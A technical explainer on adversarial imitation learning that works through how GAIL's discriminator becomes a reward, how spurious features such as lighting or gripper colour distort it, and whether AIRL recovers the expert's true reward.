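# Do adversarial imitation discriminators learn the task or the quirks that separate expert from learner?

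## How does a classifier that tells expert from learner become a reward?

Adversarial imitation learning methods train a machine to act by example. The examples come from an expert, which may be a person, a working controller or a stronger model. The learner is the policy in training. A classifier called the discriminator takes in samples of behaviour from both and outputs D, the probability that a sample came from the expert. The learner then trains to raise D. Nobody specifies the task, and the discriminator's training data label only the source of each sample, not how well it went. So it is unclear whether a reward built this way captures what the expert was trying to do, or only incidental differences between the two sets of data.

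### States, actions, policies and reward

At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the angles of a robot's joints and the position of a block on a table. The robot takes an action, such as a set of motor commands, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is a function that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A reward is a number that grades how desirable each step was, and reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the largest total reward. The total usually gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) set out the same terms at the start of their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

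All of this assumes that someone can write the reward. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) contrasts chess, where the reward can be one point for a win, with driving, where it would have to balance late braking, slow progress and many other factors. Yet plenty of people can drive a car. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about legged robots. Engineers find it hard to specify what makes a movement look natural, but they have plenty of recordings of people moving. Imitation learning uses such recordings, called demonstrations, in place of a reward.

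### Copying the actions directly

Behavioural cloning is the straightforward way to use demonstrations. It uses supervised learning on recorded state-action pairs to train the policy to predict the expert's action from the state. It needs no reward and no practice in the environment.

Behavior cloning's well-known weakness is that errors compound. Suppose the learner slips with a small probability ε at each of H steps. One slip can take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where its predictions are worse, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. With H chances to slip and up to H steps lost each time, the damage can grow as εH². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) finds this argument too pessimistic for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert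 always acts the same way in the same state, and one set of parameters serves all time steps, the shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to H. In experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen the shortfall once the reward was normalised for length.

The question remains open for robots. When actions are continuous, such as torques, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this. Still, cloning is the usual choice for large models. The general-purpose robot models described in *LA4VLA* (2026) typically learn by predicting actions from large collections of demonstrations. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026),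 which studies the adversarial approach, concedes that the success of cloning rules out any universal claim that a learner must practise in the environment.

Adversarial imitation makes the learner practise. It learns a reward that separates expert behaviour from learner behaviour, and improves the policy under that reward. The learner therefore experiences the consequences of its own mistakes during training, and the reward covers states that no demonstrator visited. This extra coverage is the method's main appeal, but it can also cause problems, because only the discriminator's output guides the learner in those states.

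### GAIL's loop

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is the standard method in this family. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted it from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images while another learns to tell them from real photographs. In GAIL, the policy replaces the image generator. Training repeats the following steps.

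1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions along the way.
2. Train the discriminator on these samples and on the demonstrations together. The loss is binary cross-entropy: −log D for each expert sample and −log(1−D) for each learner sample. A learner sample that gets D = 0.9 costs 2.3, and one that gets D = 0.1 costs only 0.1.
3. Compute a reward from D for every state-action pair that the policy visited.
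4. Improve the policy on that reward with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and return to step 1.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes essentially the same cycle nine years later. The reward keeps changing because the discriminator is trained again each round against a different learner.

Ho and Ermon wrote the loop as a single expression, which the discriminator's updates push up and the policy's updates push down. Their D stands for the probability of the learner. With D as the probability of the expert, the expression reads:

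min over π, max over D: E[log D(s, a)] over expert samples + E[log(1 − D(s, a))] over learner samples − λH(π)

Here π is the learner's policy, s is a state, a is an action, and each E is a discounted average. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ sets how much weight that randomness gets. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task but one.

The quantity that this game matches is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy gets into each situation and what it does there:

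ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

In words, ρ(s, a) counts the visits to state s in which the policy takes action a, with later visits counting for less. Every valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that reproduces the expert's frequencies has reproduced the expert's policy. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same total under every reward defined on states and actions, including the intended one that nobody managed to write down. The best argument for the approach is that if the match is perfect, it does not matter what the discriminator measured during training.

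A perfect match is impractical because a few demonstrations leave most state-action pairs in a large environment with a count of zero, and under exact matching the learner could never visit those pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore minimise a distance between the two occupancy measures. With the best possible discriminator, the cross-entropy part of the expression equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only when they are identical.

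### How well it worked, and at what price

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid walk. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on each task's true cost function, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of expert performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never passed 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a task with a simple arm.

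GAIL's margin over behavioral cloning is partly due to how the two are tested. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the standard set-up keeps only every twentieth time step of a demonstration to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given the full recordings. They also report that GAIL could learn from 200 expert transitions taken from four episodes, but might need as many as 25 million steps of its own in the environment.

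Starting from a cloned policy mostly does not save this practice, though Ho and Ermon expected it to save much of it. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than half a million agents to compare design choices, saw cloned policies deteriorate soon after adversarial training began, because the first updates came from randomly initialised networks, including the discriminator. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, then proved that cloning reduces the error in the starting policy but not in the starting reward, and proposed pretraining both. The deterioration shows that a learner that already behaves tolerably will unlearn that behaviour if the discriminator rewards different behaviour.

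In their survey, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe GAIL as a turning point for the field and the origin of a large family of methods. Some of these methods handle experts who do the same thing in several ways, which GAIL tends to blur into an average. Others clip the reward to stop it from exploding, or replace the classifier with a different kind of network. The survey also lists persistent problems that appear in the early papers: too much practice, unstable training, and a reward that keeps shifting. These methods are still used, and legged and humanoid robots are one of their active areas in 2026.

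### Three ways to turn D into a number

Step 3 of the loop does not specify a reward formula. Three are common, and the table gives their values (with natural logarithms) for a sample that the discriminator classifies as the learner's, one it cannot classify either way, and one it classifies as the expert's.

| Discriminator reward | Sign | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | always positive | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
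| log D | always negative | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1−D) | either | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

GAIL uses the reward −log(1−D). *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this the positive reward and log D the negative reward. The difference log D − log(1−D) is the logit, the discriminator's output before it is converted into a probability. In theory, the logit estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, which is how much more often a sample occurs in the expert's data than in the learner's. It came into use as a reward with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a variant of GAIL.

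A reward that is positive at every step encourages the learner to prolong episodes, while one that is always negative encourages it to end them early. Orsini and colleagues found that the logit worked best when another trained policy had produced the demonstrations, and −log(1−D) worked best when people had. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to evolve new reward formulas, keeping those whose learners ended up behaving most like the expert. The best one outperformed the human-designed formulas on benchmarks that were not used in the search.

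But choosing among the three common formulas can't fix a discriminator that has learned the wrong thing. All three rewards increase with D, so if an irrelevant feature raises D, it raises the reward under every formula. The formulas rank any two samples in the same order, but differ in how much the reward grows for a given increase in D.

### Provenance used as a grade

The label in step 2 records which source a sample came from. Step 3 uses the output of the classifier trained on those labels as a grade. For example, *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) trains its discriminator with label 1 for reference motion and label 0 for the policy's motion, then uses the output as a "style reward". That name covers only style, and humanoid projects often add a separate, hand-written reward for the task. In plain GAIL, the discriminator's output is the only reward, so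 it has to represent everything the expert was doing.

Ho and Ermon called the discriminator a "local cost function" that moves the policy toward regions it classifies as expert-like. They did not claim that it measured quality. Kostrikov and colleagues caution that GAIL's rewards might not correspond to any true reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents AIRL as a method that, unlike GAIL, recovers the expert's reward function.

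In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) had human operators demonstrate lifting a block with a simulated robot arm. In one version of the task, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the learner's. The height of the block above the table is a task-relevant feature, because it helps to tell expert from learner and bears on how well the task is done. The gripper's colour is a quirk, which Żołna and colleagues call a "spurious feature". It separates expert from learner just as well, perhaps better, but has no bearing on the task. Cross-entropy has no term that distinguishes task-relevant features from quirks.

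A discriminator that relies on the block's height gives the learner more reward when the block goes up. One that relies on the gripper's colour gives every frame from the learner a low D, whether the block is in the air or on the table, and the learner cannot change that colour. The argument from occupancy measures doesn't help because it applies to a learner that has matched the expert, and no policy can match the expert's gripper colour.

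The problem may hardly show early in training. An unpractised learner doesn't lift the block, so the block's height is enough to tell expert from learner, and telling them apart is nearly the same as judging how well the task was done. Żołna and colleagues argue that the problem grows as the learner gets better at lifting, because height then separates the two less and less and the discriminator has to rely on whatever differences remain.

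Quirks can be subtler than a painted gripper. Robot researchers often fit recorded human poses to a robot's body before training, and Zhang and colleagues note that this step can leave the expert's feet sliding along the ground or sinking into it. The simulated learner has to obey physics, so the discriminator can use these faults to tell the two sets of motion apart, regardless of how either walks. If it does, planting a foot firmly lowers the learner's reward.

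## What does a perfect discriminator measure?

In practice, a discriminator is a neural network of limited size trained on limited data, and either limit can cause errors. To isolate the effect of the training objective, suppose that the discriminator can represent any function and trains on unlimited samples from the expert and the current learner. Its output then follows a short formula that gives a quirk the same weight as a task-relevant feature that separates the two sources equally well.

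### The optimal output

Take one possible sample x, such as a particular state-action pair. Write p_E(x) for its frequency in the expert's behaviour and p_L(x) for its frequency in the learner's. If the two sources supply equal numbers of samples, x contributes this much to the quantity that the discriminator maximises:

p_E(x) · log D(x) + p_L(x) · log(1 − D(x))

An unlimited discriminator can set D separately for every x. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_E/D = p_L/(1 − D), and therefore

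D*(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_L(x))

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this for the image-generating networks that GAIL later adapted. If the expert produces x three times as often as the learner does, D* is 0.75. Dividing D* by 1 − D* leaves p_E/p_L, the density ratio, so the logit is its logarithm:

log D* − log(1 − D*) = log [p_E(x) / p_L(x)]

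Having more samples from one class only shifts every logit by the same constant. Researchers still train classifiers to estimate this ratio. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

So a perfect discriminator measures how often the expert does something relative to the learner. This ratio indicates quality only to the extent that the expert does useful things more often than the learner. Anything both do equally often gets a logit of zero, however essential it is to the task.

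For a state-action pair, the logit splits in two:

log [p_E(s) / p_L(s)] + log [π_E(a | s) / π_L(a | s)]

The first part compares how often expert and learner reach the state, and the second compares what they do there. Behavioural cloning uses only the second. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) argue in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that matching states accounts for most of the adversarial methods' advantage. To test this, they built a variant that uses the same distance measure as cloning but compares states as well as actions. With four demonstrations of a simulated running robot, cloning scored −62, the usual logit reward 8,043 and the variant 7,924. But a state contains whatever the sensors record, so the comparison that gives adversarial methods their advantage also includes details such as the lighting and the colour of the gripper.

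### The reward moves with the learner

Because p_L is in the denominator, the ideal reward changes whenever the learner does, even though the task stays the same. If the learner picks up one of the expert's habits, the reward for that habit shrinks. When the two sets of frequencies match everywhere, D* is 0.5 everywhere, so every common reward formula gives a constant and the discriminator has lost whatever it had learned about the task.

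*f-IRL* (2020) argues that a fully trained discriminator does not provide a fixed reward, because its output depends on the current policy. The reward also depends on which learner samples are used. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from text generation, in which the expert gives answer A 80 per cent of the time, the learner gives it 20 per cent of the time, and both otherwise give answer B. The ideal reward gap between A and B is 2.77, but it falls to 2.01 if half the learner's samples come from an older version that gave both answers equally often.

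D* also gives an unpractised learner little guidance. It is zero wherever the expert never goes, because p_E is zero there. A gripper that closes a millimetre short of the block gets the same D* as one that hits the wall, if the expert never did either. If a real discriminator scores the near miss higher, it does so because a network's outputs tend to vary smoothly, which a perfect discriminator's need not. Goodfellow and colleagues ran into a related problem early in training, when their discriminator rejected generated images so confidently that log(1 − D) gave the generator almost nothing to learn from.

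### Success and brightness

Suppose a sample records only whether the robot succeeded and whether the background was bright. The expert succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the learner 50 per cent. The background is bright in 95 per cent of the expert's samples and 50 per cent of the learner's. Brightness and success are independent in both datasets.

| Sample | Density ratio | D* | Logit | −log(1−D*) |
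|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, bright | 3.42 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.49 |
| Success, dark | 0.18 | 0.15 | −1.71 | 0.17 |
| Failure, bright | 0.38 | 0.28 | −0.97 | 0.32 |
| Failure, dark | 0.02 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 |

A failure against a bright background earns a higher reward than a success against a dark one. Success and brightness are independent, so each density ratio is a product and each logit is the sum of a success term and a brightness term. Success contributes log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and failure log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, a gap of 2.20. A bright background contributes 0.64 and a dark one −2.30, a larger gap of 2.94. The logit is therefore −0.97 for a failure against a bright background and −1.71 for a success against a dark one.

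If the learner improves until it succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the success gap falls to log(0.9/0.85) − log(0.1/0.15) = 0.46. The brightness gap is still 2.94, more than six times as large.

Żołna and colleagues expect the discriminator to rely more on quirks as the learner improves. In the ideal case, brightness takes up a larger share of the reward because the weight on success shrinks, while the weight on brightness doesn't grow. A network with limited capacity could well also increase the weight on brightness.

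### When the learner cannot change the quirk

Brightness now dominates the reward, but under the logit formula this need not change what the learner should do. If the lighting varies independently of the robot's actions, the brightness term averages −0.83 per step under every policy. It therefore lowers every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) proved a general version in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose one part of the state evolves independently of the actions, and the reward is the sum of one term for that part and another for everything else. Then any policy that is best for the second term alone is also best for the sum. Their motivating case was a mobile-phone network whose performance depends heavily on how many customers are using it.

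Both conditions can fail in imitation. If most of the expert's failures happened in the dark, the density ratio no longer factors into success and brightness, so the logit no longer splits into separate terms. The brightness term is the same for every policy only if every policy runs for the same number of steps. A robot that can end an episode early has a reason to do so in the dark, where each further step lowers its total reward by 2.30.

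Even a harmless reward term adds noise. Dietterich and colleagues give a bound on how many trial runs suffice to estimate a policy's total reward to a given precision, and the bound grows in proportion to the variance of that total. In the example with one-step episodes, when the learner succeeds half the time, the success term has a variance of 1.21 and the brightness term 2.17, so including brightness multiplies the bound by 2.8. Once the learner succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the success term's variance falls to 0.027 and the multiplier rises to about 80. The learner can remove some of this noise by predicting its reward from the visible lighting and subtracting the prediction, but it first has to learn to make that prediction.

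The quirk does more harm under GAIL's own formula, −log(1−D). With a perfect discriminator, this equals log(1 + p_E/p_L), and the 1 inside the logarithm prevents the product from splitting into a sum. Without the brightness feature, the reward gap between success and failure would be log 2.8 − log 1.2 = 0.85. With it, the gap is 1.16 in bright episodes and about 0.15 in dark ones. So in the dark half of its episodes, the learner has about a sixth of the incentive to succeed that it would have without the quirk. When the learner succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the gap in dark episodes is 0.04, compared with 0.21 without the quirk.

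Żołna and colleagues used −log(1−D) as the reward, and they say features beyond the learner's control, such as overall brightness, are especially troublesome. The arithmetic for that formula supports this. Their differently coloured gripper is a more extreme case, in which the density ratio, and therefore the reward, is close to zero in every frame the learner produces. With the logit as the reward, success still gets a higher reward in theory, but only if the network can tell a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a hundred thousand.

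### When the learner can copy the quirk

If the robot has a light switch, a learner that maximises this reward will turn the light on, even if it succeeds somewhat less often as a result. At 85 per cent success, one more percentage point of bright episodes raises the reward as much as 6.4 more points of success.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, illustrate this with a camera operator. A classifier that separates pictures of cows from pictures of camels may rely on the background, because the two animals usually appear in different landscapes. An operator who uses such a classifier's output to aim the camera may end up pointing it at scenery with no animal in it. They expect that an imitation learner may likewise settle in states unrelated to meaningful behaviour.

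The adversarial loop offers some protection. Once the learner's episodes are bright 95 per cent of the time, brightness no longer helps the next discriminator tell learner from expert, and the reward for it disappears. If the learner never turns the light off, dark samples become more typical of the expert, and the reward begins to favour them. The learner ends a successful run with the expert's irrelevant habit at the expert's frequency, which may do no harm. The habit does more harm when it competes with the task, or when the learner can copy it only in part, as with the sliding feet in motion fitted to a robot's body. If training stops early, or someone freezes the discriminator mid-run, the exchange rate of 6.4 to 1 remains.

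### When the quirk exists only in the sample

Lighting and habits are real differences between expert and learner, and further demonstrations would confirm them. With a finite dataset, the discriminator can also use differences that appear in the recordings only by chance. Suppose there are ten demonstrations, and the scene has a thousand yes-or-no details that have nothing to do with the task, each equally likely to be yes or no in any demonstration. A given detail has a 1 in 512 chance of being the same in all ten, so about two of the thousand will look like fixed traits of the expert.

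In the extreme case, the discriminator memorises the demonstrations. It can then output 1 for every recorded sample and 0 for everything else, including a new episode by the same expert, so all of the learner's behaviour earns the same reward. Żołna and colleagues found that discriminators in one block-lifting task had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. The robot cannot choose where the blocks start, so this accident of the sample had the same effect as a quirk beyond the learner's control. If the learner can reproduce a memorised detail, such as the angle of the arm at rest, it will copy that accidental detail.

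Goodfellow and colleagues anticipated the problem. Training the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would cause overfitting, so they alternated a few discriminator updates with one generator update. More demonstrations also help against memorised details, but they only make the discriminator more certain about a difference in lighting.

### Does imitation need a task reward at all?

So far, this report has considered what the discriminator measures while expert and learner still differ. A defender of the method can argue that the discriminator never has to identify the task, because a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure earns the same total as the expert under any reward.

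Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, prove a version of this reply that also covers imperfect matches. They call the average of a function over a policy's behaviour a moment, and treat imitation as a game in which the discriminator picks the function whose moments differ most between learner and expert. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the true reward r is unknown but always between −1 and 1. Let J be a policy's expected total reward. The argument takes three steps.

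1. The shortfall J(expert) − J(learner) is the difference between the expert's and the learner's totals under r.
2. If r belongs to the class of functions available to the discriminator, that difference can't exceed the largest difference that any function in the class produces.
3. If training has brought the largest difference down to ε per step, the shortfall is at most 2Tε. The 2 is there because the functions in the game run only from −½ to ½.

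With 200 steps and ε = 0.01, the learner's total is within 4 points of the expert's, on a scale from −200 to 200. The bound grows linearly with T, not quadratically. It holds for any algorithm that solves the game, and Swamy and colleagues count GAIL among the methods that solve this game or a related one. The result is the strongest argument for ignoring what the discriminator has learned, but its scope depends on several premises.

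*The true reward is in the class.* Ho and Ermon warned that if the class leaves out the expert's true cost function, a learner can match or beat the expert on every function in the class without behaving like the expert. This favours large neural networks. But a class wide enough to contain an unknown reward probably also contains functions that memorise the demonstrations, and the theorem counts errors in estimating the expert's averages as part of ε. A narrower class can work better if the designer knows what to leave out. In a toy drone task by Swamy and colleagues, the expert passed trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and learners that matched the average action flew straight into them. A learner got through when the functions measured whether it swerved but not which way, a choice that required knowing the direction was irrelevant.

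The reward must also depend only on what the functions can take as input. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) considers experts who act on information hidden from the learner. Direct moment matching is impossible in that setting because the learner can't evaluate functions of information it doesn't have.

*The learner can behave like the expert.* Swamy and colleagues assume that the learner can adopt the expert's policy, which guarantees that ε can reach zero. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that exact matching is often infeasible, especially because learners usually draw their actions from a simple bell-shaped distribution.

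A quirk the learner can't control breaks the same premise. In the brightness example, suppose the discriminator outputs ½ in the dark and −½ in the light. Its output averages 0 for the learner and −0.45 for the expert, and no policy can close that gap. ε therefore can't fall below 0.45, and the bound allows a shortfall of at least 0.9 per step. If success counts as 1 and failure as −1, the expert averages 0.8, so the bound can't rule out a learner that succeeds 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than the learner's 50 per cent at the start of the example.

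In this version of the game, the quirk also hides real progress. If the discriminator may use any function of success and brightness between −½ and ½, its best score is exactly 0.45 against every learner that succeeds between 81 and 99 per cent of the time. A learner at 81 per cent therefore gains nothing by improving to the expert's 90. With GAIL's logarithmic loss, when success and brightness are independent, the distance is still smallest at 90 per cent and the quirk only weakens the pull towards it, although the guarantee no longer explains why the learner gets there.

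The theorem assumes that training finds a near-equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve by much. Swamy and colleagues prove that a procedure for finding one can be efficient in finite problems, if each round can use a method that already finds the best reply. They also describe a case where finding that reply is hard. In a branching environment with 4 actions and 20 steps, a learner that has to match whole episodes faces 4²⁰ routes, about a trillion, while one that learns the expert's action one step at a time faces only 80 options.

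A low ε is also hard to confirm. The theorem requires that no function in the class can separate expert from learner, but in practice the only evidence is that one trained network has failed to do so. That network may be undertrained, or it may be relying on a quirk that the learner has just matched.

The reply is therefore sound where the learner can reproduce everything in the discriminator's input, the demonstrations are plentiful and training converges. Those conditions are more plausible for a simulated walker imitating another simulated walker than for a robot imitating a person on video. Even when they hold, the guarantee covers only the policy, not the reward. At a perfect match the discriminator's reward is constant, so it can't be used to train another robot. A reward that stays useful after training requires a discriminator with a different structure. *A Connection between Generative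 Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) suggested building the learner's own probabilities into the formula for D, so that at the optimum the part the discriminator has to learn no longer depends on the learner. AIRL developed from this suggestion.

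## Does AIRL recover the expert's goal?

AIRL is meant to learn a reward that can train a new policy when the environment or the robot's body changes. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like other inverse reinforcement learning methods, it infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, which is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour.

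### Why behaviour doesn't settle the reward

Suppose a robot moves between a hall and two rooms. The left door leads to room A, the right door to room B, and both rooms lead only back to the hall. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each visit to A, -1 for each visit to B, and 0 for the hall. The best policy is to always take the left door.

The reward could instead be on the doors, so that choosing left earns 1, choosing right loses 1, and the rooms are worth nothing. Every round trip earns the same total as before, so an observer who sees only the robot's behaviour can't tell which reward it is pursuing. But if a builder swaps the rooms behind the doors, a robot pursuing the room reward will go right, to A, while one pursuing the door reward will still go left, which now leads to B. Fu and colleagues use an abstract version of this example.

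Moving the reward in this way is a case of reward shaping, which adds terms that change a reward's values but not which policy is best:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. In the example, Φ is 1 in room A, −1 in room B and 0 in the hall, with no discounting. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it, so over a long episode only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, without knowledge of the environment's dynamics, no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

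Engineers sometimes add shaping because it can speed up learning. In inverse reinforcement learning it is a problem, since a shaped reward can have the layout of the training environment built into it. Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in question. They prove that a reward must depend only on the state to be disentangled for all dynamics.

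### AIRL's discriminator

AIRL keeps GAIL's loop and its cross-entropy loss, but fixes the form of the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The discriminator learns g, which is supposed to hold the reward, and h, which is supposed to absorb any shaping. It doesn't have to learn π(a | s), because the program reads that directly from the learner's policy. The learner's reward is the discriminator's logit, f − log π(a | s). The −log π(a | s) term is larger for actions the learner rarely takes, so the learner in effect maximises f plus a bonus for randomness.

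The argument that g recovers the true reward r takes five steps.

1. A perfect discriminator's logit is log [p_E(s)/p_L(s)] + log [π_E(a | s)/π(a | s)], as the previous section showed. Setting this equal to f − log π(a | s) gives f = log π_E(a | s) + log [p_E(s)/p_L(s)].
2. If the learner matches the expert, both reach every state equally often and the second term is zero. D is then 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but f is log π_E(a | s), which still differs between actions.
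3. Suppose the expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q\*(s, a), where Q\* is the total that follows from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, including the bonus for randomness. Then log π_E(a | s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), where V\* is the value of the state itself. This difference is the action's advantage. If the expert goes left nine times in ten, left has an advantage of −0.11 and right −2.30.
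4. If every action has one certain outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, then Q\*(s, a) = r(s) + γV\*(s′). So g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) must equal r(s) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s) for every possible move.
5. Rearranging gives g(s) − r(s) − h(s) + V\*(s) = γ[V\*(s′) − h(s′)]. The left side doesn't depend on s′, so V\* − h must be equal at all states that the robot can reach from s in one step. If chains of such overlaps connect every state to every other, V\* − h is a single constant c, and g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c.

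So g equals the true reward up to a constant. The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length. Otherwise it rewards the learner for prolonging episodes or cutting them short.

The condition in step 5, called decomposability, requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The table lists this condition with the other assumptions. The last two are part of the general framework but are not stated in the theorem.

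| Assumption | What it does in the argument | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward depends only on the state | Lets g represent it | A penalty on motor effort |
| Actions have certain outcomes | Makes step 4 exact | Gusts of wind |
| Decomposability | Leaves only a constant undetermined | The hall and two rooms |
| The learner matches the expert | Removes the state term in step 2 | A gripper of another colour |
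| The expert's choices follow exp Q\* | Turns log π_E into an advantage | An expert with irrelevant habits |
| The discriminator is perfect | Gives f its optimal value | A handful of demonstrations |

The hall and rooms show what can happen without decomposability. The hall leads to both rooms, so A and B are linked to each other, but neither is linked to the hall. Suppose the reward is 5 for the hall, −4 for room A and −6 for room B. A round trip still totals 1 through A and −1 through B, so this reward fits the robot's behaviour as well as the true one does, and it too depends only on the state. But under this reward, a robot that could wait in the hall would stay there forever, earning 5 per step, although the true reward for waiting is 0. If the robot had been able to wait in the hall during training, all three states would have been linked and the false reward would not have fitted its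 behaviour.

### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small problems with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities. Every episode started in state 1, and any action taken in state 0 earned a reward of 1. When g could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped reward.

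They then tried two simulated control tasks that changed between training and testing. In the first, a point had to get around a wall in a maze to reach a goal, and the opening moved from the left in training to the right in testing. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run, and two of its front legs were shrunken and disabled at test time. They trained a new policy on each of the rewards learned by AIRL and by an earlier method that classifies whole episodes. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

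| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward from state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward from state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-episode method, reward from state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, it was the only learned reward that produced forward movement, with the robot turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. But it reached only 41 per cent of the score achieved with the true reward. GAIL's row isn't directly comparable because it tests a fixed policy on the changed body. That policy failed, but the result doesn't show how well a new policy trained on GAIL's reward would have done.

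Two details of the set-up probably helped. First, g was a linear function of the state in the control tasks, while h was a neural network. A linear function can reward forward speed but has little capacity to memorise particular postures. Second, Fu and colleagues included learner samples from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training. They had found that a reward taken from the end of training tends to account only for the current policy's behaviour and to lose the signal it gave earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch with it. This problem does not arise in the theorem, because its g no longer depends on the learner.

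Restricting g to the state can also make imitation worse. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 when g could use actions and 892 when it could not, with no change between training and testing. The expert scored 1,811. Without the restriction, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well on the standard tasks.

### Failed replications

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the ant result. *f-IRL* ran AIRL on the same task with the original environment code, could not match the published score, and reported the original numbers instead. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version of AIRL that reuses old experience so that the learner needs less practice. Its reward failed to teach the altered ant to walk. The paper suggests that the original changes to the legs may have happened to suit the task, since some bodies make walking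 easier to learn.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds a bonus for randomness. The best results came from using PPO while AIRL learned the reward, then SAC to train a new policy on that reward. Across three maze transfers and two ant transfers, one of them to an ant with legs twice as long, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. The good results also held for rewards saved at several points late in training, so they didn't depend on a lucky stopping time.

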